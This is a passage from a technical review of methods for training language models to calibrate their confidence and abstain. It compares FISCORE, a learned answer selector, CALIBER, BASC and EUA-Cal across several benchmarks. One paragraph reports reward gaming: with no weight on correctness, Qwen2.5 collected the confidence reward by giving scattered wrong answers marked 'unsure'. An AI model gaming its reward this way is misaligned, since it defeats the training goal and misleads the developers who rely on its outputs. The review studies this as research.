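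Switching from supervised training to reinforcement learning adds about 16 points on average across the three new datasets and both models, and switching to FISCORE adds another 8. About two thirds of FISCORE's advantage over supervised training on entropy labels therefore comes from the switch to reinforcement learning, before the finer labels are introduced. On Natural Questions, however, the switch to FISCORE adds more than the switch to reinforcement learning.

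The 16 points may not all come from reinforcement learning either, because the models also differ in answer format. The supervised models replace an answer with "I don't know", while the reinforcement-learning models always answer and then add "sure" or "unsure". This difference can matter a lot even without training. When Llama3 was only prompted, asking for "sure" or "unsure" instead of allowing "I don't know" raised its score by 10.5 points on TriviaQA and lowered it by 27.1 on Natural Questions.

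The last 8 points also have more than one possible cause. FISCORE's total reward gives a correct answer four times the weight of an appropriate confidence tag. An and Xu call the reward the primary difference between FISCORE and the reinforcement-learning control, but they don't describe the control's reward, so it may have put less weight on correctness. This explanation fits the accuracy figures on ParaRel, where FISCORE raised Llama3's accuracy from 48.8% to 59.4%, while the control lowered it to 35.1%.

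The weight on correctness has a very large effect. When An and Xu set it to zero, Qwen2.5 abstained on almost every question, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking each one "unsure". The score rose steadily as they increased the weight. A cleaner test of the labels would give both methods the same correctness reward and change only the rule for "sure" and "unsure".

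An and Xu also removed training questions with a semantic entropy below 1, because keeping them could make the model abstain too rarely. For example, a question with seven "Paris" answers, two "Lyon" and one "Rome" has an entropy of 0.80, so it would have been removed. This filter is another way to adjust how often the model abstains. They chose the number of samples after looking at results on TriviaQA, which makes TriviaQA a less independent test than the other two datasets.

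The combined score sorts questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, but it has no category for questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model gets right. There must have been such questions on ParaRel, because FISCORE improved accuracy there. FISCORE's lower combined score on ParaRel therefore doesn't establish that R-Tuning made the model more useful there.

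### Training a separate selector

Terven and colleagues compared two methods: training a model to abstain, and training a second component to decide which of the model's answers to release. They used Qwen3-14B, trained on TriviaQA, and tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open.

Their selector is a version of the same model with a small set of additional trained parameters:

1. Have the original model give four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, one by taking the likeliest token at each step and three by sampling.
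2. Mark the 8,000 answers right or wrong by exact matching.
3. Train the selector to predict the mark from the question and the answer, using the difference between its logits for "True" and "False".
4. Fit logistic scaling to the selector's scores on 500 other TriviaQA questions.
5. Release an answer only if its corrected probability is above τ.

The baseline is the filter described in the previous section, which applies logistic scaling to the original model's P(True). Coverage and mean score are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, while selective risk is calculated from the pooled answers given at both. Each trained method has results from three training runs.

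| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Risk | Mean score | NQ-Open: coverage | Risk | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told τ | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.2786 |
| Best reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Filter on P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |
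| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter on average and made fewer errors. Nearly all of the rise in coverage came from the stricter threshold, τ = 0.85, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions and the selector answered 20.9%, with a risk of 11.3%. At τ = 0.65, coverage was almost the same (40.9% for the selector and 40.2% for the filter), but the selector's risk was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter.

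The additional labels alone don't account for the gain. Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels to fit a logistic function to the original P(True) scores. The rescaled version had a mean score of 0.0241, no better than the ordinary filter. Unlike rescaling, training the selector changed how the answers were ranked. The selector's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True).

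The better ranking carried over to NQ-Open, where AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.787 and the Brier score after scaling fell from 0.237 to 0.172. The thresholds did not carry over, because the logistic scaling still reflected the model's performance on the much easier TriviaQA. The selector's answers were right 54.3% of the time at τ = 0.65 and 66.2% of the time at τ = 0.85, so in both cases a user would have done better with a system that always abstained.

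Strict grading made the result on NQ-Open look somewhat worse than it was. After Terven and colleagues corrected the grades on the responses they had reviewed by hand, the selector's mean score rose from −0.0120 to −0.0040 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.006). The selector may have been about as good as always abstaining, but there is still no evidence that it was better.

#### The reinforcement-learning runs

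For the other approach, they trained Qwen3-14B to choose between an answer and "IDK" under the scoring rule with threshold τ. Four versions of the training, with three runs each, tested three design choices:

- comparing eight responses at a time instead of four raised the mean score on TriviaQA by 0.008;
- practicing each question at three thresholds instead of one raised it by 0.010;
- making the penalty depend on the stated threshold, instead of fixing it at 0.75, raised it by 0.036.

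None of these differences is reliable. The three runs behind the largest one gave +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019, and its 99% interval was −0.022 to 0.084. The models also barely responded to the threshold in the prompt, τ. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 percentage points in the version whose penalty depended on τ, and by 2.2 points in the version with a fixed penalty.

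In an earlier round of experiments, Qwen3-14B scored much higher when training penalized mistakes than when it rewarded only correctness. At thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80, the gain was 0.17 on TriviaQA and 0.31 on NQ-Open, though the mean score on NQ-Open was still −0.04.

The comparison between the selector and reinforcement learning is uneven. The selector trained on 2,000 questions, but each reinforcement-learning run trained on only 504, after Terven and colleagues halved the number to save time. The selector still took much less time to train, with its three runs taking 1.9 hours in total and the twelve reinforcement-learning runs taking 23.7.

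### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change of subject. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 math problems, then tested them on difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA) and short factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA).

A model trained with CALIBER outputs its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. At first it has only the question, so the target is the share of its attempts at that question that are correct. The target for the final confidence is whether the given answer is correct, since the model can by then also use its reasoning and answer. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the early target is 75% in all eight responses, and the final target is 100% in the six correct responses and 0% in the other two. The reward includes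 a squared-error penalty for each confidence, along with the usual reward for a correct answer.

Finlay and colleagues compared this method with simplified versions of earlier methods, which each state confidence only once. One states it before reasoning, and the others, shown in the table, state it after the answer. All methods started from the same model and used the same data and reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives ECE for the final confidence, with the 7-billion-parameter model first.

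| Target for confidence | Math | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward for correctness) | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.789 / 0.942 |
| This answer's outcome (RLCR) | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.161 / 0.144 | 0.546 / 0.437 |
| Share of attempts correct | 0.079 / 0.039 | 0.218 / 0.090 | 0.121 / 0.183 | 0.464 / 0.492 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.059 / 0.027 | 0.127 / 0.100 | 0.141 / 0.119 | 0.540 / 0.374 |
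| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.296 / 0.399 |
| CALIBER, targets swapped | 0.024 / 0.087 | 0.123 / 0.143 | 0.128 / 0.256 | 0.529 / 0.536 |

CALIBER mainly improved the level of confidence, with the lowest ECE in five of the six tests on new subjects. But training a single confidence on the share of correct attempts was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It gave a higher AUROC in five of the six tests, for example 0.840 against CALIBER's 0.809 for the smaller model on TriviaQA.

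The models' stated confidence is more useful on some datasets than others. On GPQA, the smaller model was right 38% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by always stating 38%. On TriviaQA, it was right 63% of the time and scored 0.173, much better than the 0.233 it would have scored by always stating 63%. SimpleQA was too hard for either model to stay calibrated. Both were right about 5% of the time, and their ECEs of 0.30 and 0.40 are very large for such low accuracy.

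The last row of the table shows the results of swapping the two targets, to test whether each confidence needs its own kind. The early confidence was trained on the individual outcome and the final confidence on the share of correct attempts. The swap made little difference to the smaller model on math, but it raised both models' ECE in every test on the new subjects.

The final confidence also trained for different lengths of time in the two versions, which complicates the comparison. When the early confidence trained together with everything else from the start, it collapsed to a few values, because reinforcement learning learns only from differences between responses. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained it alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in the smaller model. That left 100 steps for the final confidence, compared with 500 in the swapped version. A model trained on math for less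 time may have had less opportunity to pick up cues specific to math.

The larger model's results make this explanation less likely. Its early confidence was trained alone for only 100 steps, which left 400 steps for training the final confidence, and its advantage over the swapped version on GPQA and TriviaQA was bigger than the smaller model's.

Finlay and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested directly, that the early confidence teaches the model to judge how hard a question is from its subject and form, separately from the evidence from a particular answer. On new subjects, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points after a correct answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one. These adjustments are small, so the final confidence was mostly set before the model did any reasoning.

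### Learning from agreement instead of correctness

All of the methods above except the entropy labels need an answer key for training. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* uses an even simpler label, which is whether two answers to the same question agree. The method, BASC, leaves the language model unchanged and learns to estimate its confidence from a single response:

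1. Have the model answer each question twice, and mark whether the second answer agrees with the first.
2. On half of the questions, train a logistic regression to predict the mark from the model's internal state after the first answer.
3. On the other half, fit an increasing function from the regression's output to the observed rate of agreement.
4. For a new question, generate one response and use the resulting value as its confidence.

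One pair of answers gives very little information about a single question, but the marks from many questions together support a graded estimate, just as right-or-wrong outcomes do. A variant skips step 2 and uses the model's token probability directly in step 3.

The experiments covered nine reasoning models, two math datasets and three question-answering datasets. Some methods fit nothing to the data, so their results help show how much of the change under a shift comes from fitting. The table gives the average ECE against correct answers when the fitting questions come from the same dataset as the test questions, and when they come from a different one.

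| Source of confidence | Math: same | Math: other | Question answering: same | Question answering: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, nothing fitted | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Written confidence, nothing fitted | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC with the learned regression | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
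| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

On familiar questions, correcting the token probability works at least as well as training a regression on the model's internal state. When the dataset changes, the corrected probability's ECE triples on math and nearly doubles on question answering. The regression's ECE rises less, presumably because the internal state contains cues that hold across datasets. But on math its ECE is 0.095, hardly better than the raw token probability's 0.101. The regression did better when only the language of the math problems changed, with an ECE of 0.076 compared with 0.135 for the token probability.

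Generating 100 answers to each new question avoids the shift altogether because it measures agreement on that question directly. Its ECE of 0.141 on question answering reflects how often the model repeats a wrong answer, which agreement alone can't measure.

When the questions change, a developer can refit BASC without knowing any of the answers, by collecting two responses to each of a few hundred new questions. Refitting a right-or-wrong method would require an answer key. The "same" columns of the table indicate how well BASC could perform after refitting.

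### Keeping the uncertainty of an earlier checkpoint

Training for too long can make a model overconfident even on questions like those it was trained on. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and other models on multiple-choice questions and found that expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early in training, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly.

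The EUA-Cal method trains a model twice. The first round saves the model from the epoch (a complete pass through the training data) with the best calibration on held-out questions. In the second round, the model learns the correct options as usual, but a penalty discourages its probabilities from moving too far from the saved model's. For instance, if the saved model gave the correct option 70%, the penalty discourages raising that to 99%. A second penalty does the same using how close the model's internal representation of each question is to the average for each answer option.

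One study fine-tuned Llama3 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge, on SciQ and on CommonsenseQA. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, and the model never abstains.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.065 | 0.017 |
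| SciQ | 92.4% | 92.2% | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 77.6% | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 73.1% | 0.254 | 0.125 |

With ordinary training, difficulty shift hurt calibration much more than content shift did. ECE hardly changed on SciQ, which was a new dataset but no harder than ARC-Easy. On the two harder datasets, ECE rose by roughly as much as accuracy fell. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was between 97% and 99% on all four datasets, so its confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the questions.

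EUA-Cal roughly halved ECE on the harder datasets, but its confidence still dropped too little on them. If this model was also overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell about half as much as its accuracy.

Calibration depends on the choice of checkpoint. When Xie and colleagues used a later, more accurate checkpoint for the penalties, ECE on ARC-Easy was 0.066, no better than with ordinary training. But the best early checkpoint is chosen on questions like those in training, and a different one might work better on other datasets.

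Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, also try to prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning. They adjust the training loss to spread out the model's probabilities on held-out questions, and report particular advantages on new domains. The adjustment uses no information about which answers are right. It should help on harder questions, where models are usually overconfident, but it would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

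### Why the scores can't be pooled

It would be convenient to put all these methods in one ranking, but the experiments reward different behavior.

| Method | Training questions | New test questions | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISCORE | ParaRel | two easier datasets, one harder | F1 for known and unknown questions |
| Selector | TriviaQA | harder | score at τ = 0.65 and 0.85 |
| CALIBER | math | harder | ECE, Brier score, AUROC |
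| BASC | several datasets | transfers in both directions | ECE, Brier score |
| EUA-Cal | ARC-Easy | two harder datasets, one about equal | ECE |

Different methods do well depending on whether the new questions are easier or harder than the training questions. Two of the three new datasets in An and Xu's experiment were easier for the models than ParaRel, so a method could gain by refusing less. The new questions were mostly harder in the experiments on the selector, CALIBER and EUA-Cal, which favors methods that make a model more cautious.

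The measures can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before training. After one kind of training, it gives 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones and refuses 70 questions. After another, it gives 58 right answers and 22 wrong ones and refuses 20. Suppose also that all the right answers are to questions the original model got right, and all the wrong ones are to questions it got wrong. An and Xu's combined score is 63 for the first version and 70 for the second. Under the scoring rule at τ = 0.85, the first version scores 0.015 per question and the second scores −0.10. The second version is better only for users with a τ below 0.62.

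Even the same F1 score for unknown questions can mean different things for different models. Refusing every TriviaQA question would give Llama3 a score of 48 and Qwen2.5 a score of 65, because Qwen2.5 originally answered more of the questions wrong.

Results from different papers are hard to compare even when they use the same dataset. The FISCORE and CALIBER experiments use TriviaQA as unfamiliar material, but Terven and colleagues trained on it. To grade answers, An and Xu check whether the model's answer contains the reference answer or the reverse, Terven and colleagues require an exact match with a listed answer, and Finlay and colleagues use a language model as the judge. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found that exact matching had marked 40 correct answers as wrong. They deliberately sampled different kinds of case, so this isn't an overall error rate, but it shows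 that grading rules can change a result.

These datasets also cover only some of the reasons for abstaining. Terven and colleagues point out that their questions all have a reference answer, whereas AbstentionBench (2025) includes questions with missing information or false premises. A model can get better at recognizing which trivia it knows and still try to answer a question that has no answer. All five studies used open or relatively small models, with at most 30 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.
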